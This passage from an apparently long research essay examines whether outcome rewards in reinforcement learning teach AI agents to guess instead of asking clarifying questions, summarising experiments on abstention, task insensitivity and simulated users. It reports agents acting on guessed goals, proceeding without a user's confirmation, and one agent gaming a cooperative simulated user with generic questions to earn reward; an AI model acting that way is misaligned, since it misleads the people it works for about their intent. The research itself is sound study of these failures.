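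When some tasks have missing information that nobody can supply, more tasks with a user who answers are needed to teach the model to ask. Suppose a user fills the gap when asked in 20% of tasks, nothing is missing in 70%, and something is missing but nobody replies in 10%. The pushes toward and away from asking then cancel exactly. Without the unanswered tasks, 20% would have been enough to teach the model to ask. If no task has a user, every push is away from asking, and no mix of tasks can teach it.

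No such threshold applies to a model that can always tell which tasks have a gap. It would learn to ask on those tasks and do the others without asking, however rare the gaps were. Real models are between these two extremes, so what they learn on one kind of task can affect what they do on another.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in video games. In one example, an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers the agent's preference for it there. Because the neural network represents the two places in partly similar ways, the preference also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. The researchers proved that under certain conditions the probability of the action shrinks exponentially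 as these reductions add up. In their networks, internal representations of different situations had correlations of 0.4 to 0.8, high enough for the effect to occur.

A model could lose the habit of asking in the same way if it trains only on tasks where questions are useless. The comparison is limited because the proof assumes that all actions start out equally likely, while a language model has already learned a lot about when people ask questions before this training begins. Still, nothing in the training would reinforce the habit.

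The usual remedy in games is to hide actions that can't work. A developer could do the same by removing the tool for asking questions from training whenever nobody would reply, so that the model isn't penalised for using it. But Zabounidis and colleagues found that a network trained with invalid actions hidden doesn't learn to recognise when those actions are valid, and it does badly once the developer stops hiding them. Even without the tool, an agent can end its turn by typing a question, and score 0.

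In all of these cases, whether the model learns to ask depends on the mix of tasks and whether a user is present, not on the outcome reward alone.

### What length adds

The calculation so far does not depend on how many actions a task takes. But length matters in several ways, not all of which favour guessing.

Rewarding finished tasks discourages questions most when nobody is there to answer them. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of stopping to ask at each action, and stopping means scoring 0. It will fail about 5% of ten-action tasks this way, but about 63% of two-hundred-action tasks. Training an agent to finish long tasks alone therefore has to make stopping very rare, including stopping to ask a question.

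Longer tasks also tend to have more gaps, which makes guessing less rewarding. If the manager's request leaves out both the currency and the region, with three equally likely options for each, a pair of guesses passes 10% of the time. With no user, the push against asking shrinks from 0.075 to 0.025. With a user who answers both questions, at a penalty of 0.1 each, asking earns 0.7 and the push towards it grows from 0.125 to 0.15. So more gaps should help a model learn to ask, if someone replies. But tasks like these may never be used in training. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model couldn't solve in a set number of attempts, which would usually rule out a task with several unguessable gaps.

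Wrong turns also waste more work in a long task. In one example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent spends 30 actions on a table for the wrong kind of quarter. An outcome reward doesn't measure this waste. An agent that rebuilds the table and passes gets the full reward, and one that fails gets 0 whether it wasted five actions or three hundred. The person waiting for the report does notice the lost time, so the longer the task, the more the reward understates how much a question would have helped them.

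On the other hand, an agent that opens forty files during a long task may find the currency in one of them and not need to ask.

Longer tasks also make it harder for a model to learn from any single decision. When the reward depends only on the outcome, a question asked at the second action shares credit with everything the agent does afterward, and the result may come two hundred actions later. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, explains that spreading one final reward over more decisions changes more of them at once without revealing which ones mattered. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* isolated the effect of length by giving agents tasks that followed the same rules and differed only in how many actions they took. Adding actions alone made training severely unstable, while bundling several steps into one action or splitting the goal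 into subgoals made it more stable. The tasks included Sudoku, sliding-block puzzles and web navigation, so the study concerns learning from long tasks in general. When an agent can ask questions, the noisier signal would probably make it slower to learn that a good question helped or that a needless one did harm.

### All-or-nothing grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state plausible falsehoods instead of admitting that they don't know partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct response and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, declining to give a definite answer is never the best choice. Even a one-in-365 guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used all-or-nothing grading, including SWE-bench, where an agent's repair to a piece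 of software either passes the tests or doesn't.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in *Nature*, includes requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit. It also describes how grading can influence models without serving as a training reward, because developers use test scores to choose their data, their methods and the models they release. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, but it made far more errors and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

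Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent that answers "I don't know" always scores 0, but one that asks a question may get a reply that leads to a correct result. In the currency example, asking earns 0.8 under this grading. The result that abstaining is never optimal therefore applies to questions only when nobody answers them. The 2025 paper also leaves out requests with more than one meaning. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error under the paper's definition, because nothing in the prompt shows what the person meant.

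Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can decide when an answer is worth the risk. If an error loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In the currency example with no user, a penalty of more than about 0.43 for a failed attempt would make stopping better than guessing. This would remove the reward for reckless guesses, but it wouldn't teach the agent to ask well, because a precise question about the currency and a vague request for more details would both score 0.

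### Objections to the argument

A capable agent needs to ask less because it can infer more. In the currency example, once the agent can infer the right currency more than 89% of the time, it does better without asking, so training that removes its questions helps it. Some of Reflection's training seems to aim at this kind of inference. Reflection wrote task descriptions at different levels of detail, and the least detailed ones omit requirements that the agent can easily infer from the context, its surroundings or common sense. In one example, a long version of a request to merge two branches of code forbids rewriting the project's history and installing extra packages, while a short version omits both restrictions.

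This objection is strong when the agent can infer the answer, but it doesn't cover facts that only another person knows, such as the manager's unrecorded exchange rate. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that even when a model can search for information, all-or-nothing grading still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing. The filters could add to the problem. If developers keep tasks whose gaps an agent can fill by inference and discard those it can't solve, the model may learn that it can always fill a gap by itself.

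An automatic check does punish wrong guesses, but no more than it punishes unanswered questions. If the currency is missing, nobody replies and the model asks half the time, the average reward is 0.15. A wrong guess and a question both score 0.15 below that average, while a successful guess scores 0.85 above it. Training most favours anything that makes guesses more accurate, such as reading old reports first. If reading them raised the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6, training would strongly reinforce that habit. The result might be an agent that investigates carefully but still guesses when it finds nothing.

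An agent's failure to ask is also weak evidence that outcome rewards caused that failure. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write software documentation, found that the agents often decided early what a document should cover and filled gaps in the evidence with plausible assumptions. It suggests coarse training rewards as a possible explanation but did not compare models trained with different rewards. A product's built-in instructions may also discourage questions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, suggest that imitating recorded examples could teach models to act without relying much on the task instructions. Separating these causes requires experiments that change the training and hold everything else constant.

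The most direct objection is that developers can choose to include a user in training. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* trains models on airline and retail customer-service tasks, with another language model playing the customer. Agents trained this way can ask readily. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers hid an identifier that the customer had given, such as one that might be needed to look up a booking, and an agent trained this way asked for it 76% of the time.

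The simulated user has to respond sensibly to questions, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a cooperative simulated user learned to ask generic questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user answered each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so the agent earned high rewards without working out what it needed to know. The researchers had to write stricter instructions for the simulated user before training the agent again.

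The tasks also have to vary. If every training task was missing a detail that the user supplied when asked, every push in the currency example would be +0.125. A model that couldn't tell complete requests from incomplete ones would learn to ask every time, and would then lose 0.1 on each request that had nothing missing.

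## What experiments show about training and the use of instructions

To test whether training makes models guess, researchers can compare a model before and after training, or train two copies that differ in only one respect. Most experiments do the first, and they tend to measure something close to asking rather than asking itself, such as whether an agent's actions depend on its instructions, or whether a model declines to answer a question that lacks necessary information.

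### Acting without a task

Liu and colleagues tested what agents do without instructions. They used three simulated environments where agents act by typing commands: ALFWorld, where they do household chores, ScienceWorld, where they carry out school science experiments, and WebShop, where they buy products online. They took 400 situations from the middle of recorded runs and replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions. The prompt told it to respond with either an action or a question for the user. Five models each gave ten responses in every situation. The table shows how often they acted instead of asking.

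| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The lower figures for GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek in ScienceWorld need careful interpretation because the researchers counted its built-in command for displaying the task as a request for information. Across the five models, this command accounted for 1,897 of about 2,035 such requests in ScienceWorld, so very few were questions to a user.

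Acting without a task isn't always guessing, because some actions, such as opening a drawer, can be useful whatever the user wants. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, check whether each action depended on the missing goal. When Qwen3-8B acknowledged in its reasoning that the task was missing but acted anyway, 48.3% of its ALFWorld actions depended on details it didn't have. The rate was much higher in WebShop, where DeepSeek acted 960 times and acknowledged the gap in 920 of those cases. All 920 of those actions depended on the missing details.

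In one WebShop example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal. It then inferred that grey was probably a requirement because it had just selected grey curtains, and it bought them. An agent on a long task could likewise treat its own early guess as evidence of what the user wants.

### When the next step looks obvious

Liu and colleagues suspected that agents carry on because the situation suggests what to do next. They sorted the situations into "cued" and "unresolved" ones. In a cued situation, recent events point to a particular action. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In an unresolved situation, the agent still has to choose an object, a destination or a procedure, such as when it has picked up the phone but hasn't taken it anywhere.

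In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in cued situations and 28.9% in unresolved ones. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2% and 1.8%. So the model can stop and request the task, but it does so much less often when there is an obvious next step. The same could happen with the quarterly report, because once the agent has filled a table with October-to-December sales, the natural next step is to add up the total, even if the manager wanted a different quarter.

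This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different situations rather than the same situations with and without a cue. The researchers also decided the groupings in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld partly by reviewing cases afterwards. They fixed the labels in advance only in WebShop, where no model's gap exceeded 11 percentage points. Qwen3-8B acted more than 90% of the time in both ALFWorld groups, so a cue made little difference to its behavior.

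### When only part of the task is missing

Real users don't write "xxxx", so in another experiment Liu and colleagues damaged the instructions less severely and let agents attempt the whole task. They shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf" in ALFWorld, removed the colours from a rule about which coloured box to choose in ScienceWorld, and added a contradictory requirement, such as a second size, to the request in WebShop. If an agent asked about the missing requirement, it received the full original task.

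The five models asked nothing in 82.2% of the 2,250 episodes in which they could ask. The success rates show that whether this is severe under-asking depends largely on the environment. The table gives these rates for two of the models, each based on 150 episodes.

| Model and environment | Full task | Damaged task, no questions allowed | Damaged task, questions allowed | Episodes with a question |
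|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, ALFWorld | 94.7% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 35.3% | 52.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, WebShop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ALFWorld | 91.3% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ScienceWorld | 83.3% | 48.0% | 58.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, WebShop | 40.7% | 28.7% | 24.7% | 0% |

In ALFWorld, the full task was worth almost nothing to these two models, since both could work out what "kettle shelf" meant. They were right not to ask. (GPT-5.6-Sol's success differed by 4 points between the two damaged conditions even though it asked no questions in either, which gives an idea of the noise.)

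In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol clearly asked too little. The full task raised its success by nearly 49 points, and it could have obtained the full task by asking, but it asked in about one episode in five. In 62 episodes it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one despite being able to ask, and in 59 of those failures it had asked nothing.

These results come from finished models, so they can't show which part of the training, if any, was responsible.

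### What changes during fine-tuning

To see the effect of training itself, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded examples of successful behaviour. They trained a separate copy of each model for each environment, for 800 steps of eight examples each, and tested the models at several points during training. The instructions in the training examples were complete.

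The researchers first measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it produces the next piece. They fed each model the same prompts and responses at every checkpoint, so any change had to come from the model. Attention to the task description generally fell during training, while attention to the current situation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most of the model's attention units gave the task description less weight at the end of training than at the start.

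A model may pay less attention to the task text without using the task less, because later parts of the prompt can carry the same information. The researchers therefore changed the task and checked whether the model's action changed too. Suppose a recording shows an agent clicking "blue" on a product page because the user wanted a blue item. The test keeps the page the same but changes the request to a red item. A model that still clicks "blue" is repeating an action that no longer fits the task.

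The researchers built 458 such cases and replayed them to confirm that the new goal was achievable. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the unsuitable action in 2.6% of responses before fine-tuning and 42.9% after. For Ministral-8B, the rate rose from 6.0% to 55.0%, and for Qwen3-8B from 0.6% to 14.3%. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations, all except Qwen3-4B in WebShop.

Part of the increase could be an artefact, because a response that the scoring program couldn't read counted as not repeating the action, and untrained models may have produced more of those. But the rate also rose between step 20 and step 800 in 20 of 21 combinations, and Ministral-8B went from 14.0% to 55.0%. Repeated training data may also have contributed to the increase. Each training set had about 1,500 examples, so a model saw each one roughly four times and may have partly memorised which actions follow which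 situations.

Two variations of the experiment make it less likely that the problem came only from a narrow training set or from examples that didn't refer back to the task. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, it still repeated unsuitable actions more often than before training, although its rate in ALFWorld was 7.2%, about half the rate after training on ALFWorld alone. Training the model on examples that restated the task before every action did not prevent the problem either. In one test, it correctly wrote that the task was to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

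Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A recorded action is often predictable from the situation alone. If the agent in the example has selected every option on a product page, the next action is probably to buy. A model can learn to predict "buy" by checking whether the product matches the request, or by relying on the pattern that people buy once they have chosen their options. Training on recorded examples rewards both methods equally. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

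### The same test after reinforcement learning

The seven models learned by imitation, but the argument about guessing concerns reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning for 200 steps in each environment. The table compares how often the model repeated the unsuitable action after this training and after fine-tuning on examples.

| Environment | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
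|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Attention to the task description also fell in all three environments after reinforcement learning, so this training can make a model less responsive to its instructions. These results don't show that it is worse than imitation, though. Its effect was smaller than imitation's in two environments and much larger in WebShop. Some of the WebShop cases test whether the agent buys a product with the wrong option selected, so the larger effect there might partly come from the model learning to buy sooner. The two kinds of training also used different amounts of data.

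None of these experiments measures whether an agent asks when instructions are incomplete. A model that clicks "blue" when the user wants red has ignored an instruction, which isn't the same as filling a gap in one. Both failures could still have the same cause, because an agent that pays little attention to its instructions is unlikely to notice that something is missing from them.

### Making the task matter

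If recorded actions are too easy to predict without the task, developers could penalise the model for ignoring it. Liu and colleagues do this with a method called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and is lower when the model finds the text more likely. For each training example, the method computes it twice for the same recorded response, once with the original task in the prompt and once with a similar but different task. It then takes the ratio:

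ratio = loss with the replacement task ÷ loss with the original task

A ratio well above 1 means that the response makes much more sense for the original task, so the model's predictions depend on it. A ratio near 1 means that the model would predict the same response either way. TPNLL adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning whenever the ratio falls below its value at the start of training:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log(starting ratio) − log(current ratio))

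Suppose a response starts with a loss of 1.0 under the original task and 2.0 under the replacement, so the ratio is 2. After some training, the losses are 0.4 and 0.6. The model now predicts the response better under both tasks, but the ratio has dropped to 1.5. The penalty for this example is 0.3 × (log 2 − log 1.5), or about 0.09. If the loss under the replacement task had fallen only to 0.8, the ratio would still be 2 and there would be no penalty.

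The researchers tested TPNLL on kinds of household chores, experiments and products that they had kept out of training. Qwen3-8B's average success rate across the three environments and three training runs was 42.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 47.6% with TPNLL. The corresponding rates were 47.1% and 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and 36.8% and 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained with TPNLL also repeated unsuitable actions less often.

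The choice of replacement task matters. With randomly chosen tasks, success was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Perhaps the model learns little from the contrast because a response about phones is already very unlikely when the task concerns kettles. Requiring a fixed gap between the two losses also worked less well, and did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for Qwen3-14B. A fixed gap may push the model to distinguish between the tasks even when the same action, such as picking up a book, is right for both. TPNLL only requires the model not to lose the sensitivity it started with.

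A related reinforcement learning method makes some failed responses less likely under a different task as well as the original one. It raised Qwen3-4B's success on unfamiliar tasks by 4 to 13 points. This could penalize a correct response, since one that failed because it put the book on the desk would be right if the replacement task asked for the desk.

In all of these tests, the agent had complete instructions for its task. A model that relies more on its instructions might also detect sooner that something is missing from them, but that remains to be tested.

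### Declining to answer

Research on abstention, or declining to give a definite answer, comes closer to the question of gaps. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model says it doesn't know, points out the problem or requests the missing information.

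The researchers compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill (70 billion parameters) is based on Llama 3.3, and s1.1 on Qwen 2.5. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, which they had been specially trained on, and they often made up the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

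The developers of both reasoning models used supervised fine-tuning, training them to imitate written reasoning, so the 24% figure isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning, though people sometimes cite it that way. DeepSeek R1 Distill imitated text from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which may have affected it indirectly, but the comparison can't separate that influence from the effects of imitation.

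Another comparison in the same paper does isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly released family of models, published a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test each stage separately. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after RLVR, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. Results were consistent for a larger version of the model.

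Tülu 3 attributes only part of the drop in abstention to RLVR. On questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, which most resemble the case of the manager's unrecorded exchange rate, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the training examples contained few such questions.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested reinforcement learning more directly. They trained four models on competition mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Before and after training, they gave each model unanswerable problems, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All four models said this less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8% on one set of problems. One problem had no unique solution because it didn't say that its list of consecutive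 numbers started at 1. A trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered confidently.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the full reward for "I don't know" on those. After this training, the model refused to answer 85% of the same set of problems, instead of 8%. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems dropped by 0 to 7 points, depending on the test.

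A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would have had no incentive to change, because refusing everything would earn at most 0.1 on average and answering would earn far more. The models must therefore have learned to recognize many of the unanswerable problems. When models can do this, training can teach the right response even if gaps are rare, as the incentive calculation suggested. Results varied by model, though, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%.

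The training also carried over to factual questions, where the three larger models' refusal rates on unanswerable ones rose to between 70% and 99%. This could reflect good judgement or excessive caution. The evaluation's answerable questions were all mathematical, so the results don't show how often the models would refuse answerable factual questions.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions and again found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. The reasoning models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued long after that.

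The researchers designed a reward that pays for a correct response and subtracts for any reasoning after the model first mentions missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of sentences after the first mention)

Suppose a model notices in sentence 5 of its reasoning that the dog's weight is missing. If it continues to sentence 20 before saying so in its answer, 75% of its reasoning came after the discovery and the reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, the reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by noticing the missing weight later, but the researchers found no sign of this.

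Training with this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average across four models, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. On unanswerable questions, average reasoning length fell from 1,261 to 591 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words).

The title overstates how much the efficiency reward improved abstention. Training the models with a reward for correct responses alone also improved it, with an accuracy loss of about 2 points. In all conditions, about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on them counted as correct. The main benefit of the efficiency reward was shorter reasoning. A plain penalty on length shortened reasoning even more, to 243 tokens, but reduced accuracy by 9 points.

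Together with the mathematics experiments, this is evidence against the claim that outcome rewards inevitably teach models to guess. The same kind of training made models abstain less often when every problem had an answer, and more often when many problems had no answer and the reward was designed to account for that.

These abstention tests all use single questions, and nobody replies to the model. A model passes if it says it needs the dog's weight. An agent halfway through a quarterly report also has to decide whether the question is worth asking, and then use the reply. The tests therefore measure only one part of asking well, which is whether a model avoids committing to an answer it can't support.

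### An older explanation

Concern that training discourages questions predates RLVR. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied how people check that they understand each other in conversation, such as by asking what someone meant or signalling that they have followed. They had language models write turns in existing dialogues and found that the models made these checks less often than people did, and tended to assume that both sides already understood each other. They also found that training on human preferences reduced these checks.

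This doesn't necessarily contradict the Tülu results, in which preference training mostly increased abstention, because the two studies measured different behaviour. A model can abstain by adding a caveat or saying that nobody knows the answer, without checking what the user meant, and people comparing responses might well prefer a careful caveat to a question. The datasets and models also differed. Still, the older finding means that if an agent rarely asks, its developers may have discouraged questions before they trained it on any long task.

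### Training with and without a user

The most direct test of the argument would be to train two copies of a model on the same incomplete tasks, one with a user who replies and one without, and compare how often each asks a useful question. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this, but several are similar.

*Not Every User Says It All* kept the tasks, the reward and the training method the same and changed only how much of the simulated customer's replies reached the agent. In some conditions, the researchers replaced a random 20% or 40% of the sentences with the marker "inaudible". They then tested every agent with both clear and partly inaudible customers.

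On retail tasks, the agent trained with 40% of sentences missing got more information out of customers. When both agents later dealt with a clear customer, the customer told this agent an average of 28.7 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1 for the agent trained with a clear customer. The conversations took no more turns. So the user an agent meets in training can change how it communicates, even when the reward stays the same. The extra information didn't raise the agent's success rate. With a clear customer it completed 47.1% of tasks, against 53.9% for the other agent, and with 40% of sentences missing the two completed about the same share.

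The same paper tested what an agent does when the customer's "yes" to a proposed action is inaudible. The untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a clear customer, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the shop's database, so the agent earned nothing for confirming. Going ahead was right in this test because the customer had said yes, but a real customer whose reply was lost might have said no. This is some of the best evidence that an outcome reward can teach an agent to skip a question. The training included a cooperative user throughout, so having someone available to answer is evidently not enough if the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent checks.

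In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) turned fully specified programming tasks into conversations in which a simulated user clarifies requirements, changes them or reports bugs. The original automatic tests still judge the final code. After training on these conversations, a 4-billion-parameter model raised its success rate on multi-turn programming problems from 23.0% to 43.2%, and the researchers found that the multi-turn conversations themselves contributed to the improvement. But each conversation ends with a message from the user and the tests score the response that follows, so the method mainly teaches a model to use what people tell it. The researchers did not measure whether the model asked better questions.

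The choice of simulated user also affects how well training works. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of an assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with, and then had 283 people try them. When the simulated user was an ordinary language model, people preferred the trained copy to the untrained assistant in 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When it was a model fine-tuned on messages from real people, they preferred the trained copy in 58%. People were judging whole conversations, so these results don't show whether the assistants differed in how they asked questions.

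*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does count questions. Its base model rarely asked any when it was free to choose, and training with a simulated user made it ask more. In a later test with real people, the trained model's results were also closer to a reference image than the base model's, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions. The improvement therefore seems to come from better questions or better use of the answers, as well as from more questions. This shows that training can teach a model to ask, as the incentive calculation predicts when somebody replies. It can't show that training without a user teaches a model not to ask, because the study had no matching copy trained that way on the same tasks. Reflection has even reported excess questions after training.

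There is even less evidence on the effect of task length. The study mentioned earlier that lengthened tasks without changing their rules found that training became unstable, but it did not involve questions. No published experiment appears to have varied only the length of training tasks and measured whether the model later asks questions. Such an experiment would need short and long versions of incomplete tasks, each with and without a user who replies, and tests with missing information that only the user could provide.

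## Noticing a gap and asking about it

An agent that guesses may be overconfident or reluctant to ask. We can tell which only if we know how confident it was and how often it is right at that level of confidence.

A model is calibrated about users' intent if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it is 90% sure what a user meant, it is right about 90% of the time. A calibrated agent can still ask too rarely. Suppose again that the right report is worth 100, the wrong one is worth 20, and asking reduces the payoff by 10. The table shows a calibrated agent that handles 300 requests and never asks.

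| Agent's confidence | Requests | Correct guesses | Value of an answer | Should it ask? | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 4 | No | No |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 24 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 | Yes | No |

This agent earns about 77 per request and would earn 92 if it asked whenever the answer was worth more than 10. An overconfident agent that was 95% sure every time would make the same guesses and earn the same. If the manager told both agents to ask whenever they were less than 87.5% sure, the calibrated agent would start asking at the right times, but the overconfident one would keep guessing.

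Calibration doesn't prevent over-asking either. An agent that couldn't tell the three groups apart might be 72% sure every time. It would be right about 72% of the time, so it would be calibrated. But it would ask about all 300 requests, including the 100 where the answer isn't worth the interruption. Asking well also requires telling clear requests from unclear ones.

### Vague software issues

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well coding agents detect that a request is missing information, ask for it, and use the answer. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues (reports of bugs or missing features) that people had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o summarised each issue so that an agent could understand the general problem but not solve it from the summary alone. In an example from *On the Quest of User-Effective AI Agents*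 (Zhou, 2026), the original issue explains that with a certain setting turned on, training data from earlier runs leaks into new decision trees. The summary mentions only a data leak with that setting in the same module.

Real users' vague issues tend to include more code snippets and error messages than these summaries do, so gaps should be easier to notice in the test than in most real issues.

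GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files to change, and it replied "I don't have that information" when a question went beyond these.

To test how well agents use answers, the researchers told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask. All six models solved significantly more issues than they did from the summaries alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The underlying rates are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder are both below 50% in one passage about this experiment but both above 50% in a breakdown of the same results.

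Getting information from a user doesn't guarantee that an agent will solve the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%, probably in part because Sonnet is the better programmer.

In the detection experiment, agents received either the full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. They were supposed to ask when given the summary but not when given the full issue, so an agent that always or never asked would be right about half the time. The researchers checked only the first three turns. They used a neutral prompt, which told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one, which told it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

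| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Asked about summaries / full issues | Accuracy, strong prompt | Asked about summaries / full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 56% / 8% | 89% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 19% / 0% | 76% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54% | 3% / 0% | 63% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 69% / 30% | 51% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 43% / 46% | 52% | 94% / 93% |
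| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% / 0% | 50% | 0% / 0% |

The stronger prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 ask about more of the summaries and fewer of the full issues. It could probably already recognise many of the gaps, although the prompt may also have made it read more carefully. With the same prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, as one would expect from a model that can't tell a summary from a full issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a moderate prompt, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The strong prompt added only needless questions.

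Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat every missed question as a failure to detect the gap, although a model that notices the gap and guesses gets the same score as one that misses it. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the prompts, but it apparently noticed a gap in one run where it had no user to ask. The issue didn't specify how to interpret two-digit years, and the model compared several standards before choosing a rule, which turned out to be right.

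When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.03 per issue and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.02. Claude got almost as much information with a third fewer questions (0.171 against 0.179 on a measure of how far the answers changed the description of the task). The researchers attribute this to Claude's habit of reading the code first and asking only about what it couldn't find there. But Qwen kept skipping the questions, so the researchers had added a stage before it started work in which it could only ask questions. Qwen therefore couldn't read the code first, which may account for some of its extra questions.

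### Recognising ambiguity when told to look for it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured noticing ambiguity and asking about it separately. They gave ten models the same 1,000 factual questions twice, once to answer and once to judge as ambiguous or not. The dataset's annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The table shows six of the models.

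| Model | Ambiguous questions it labelled ambiguous | Clear questions it labelled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
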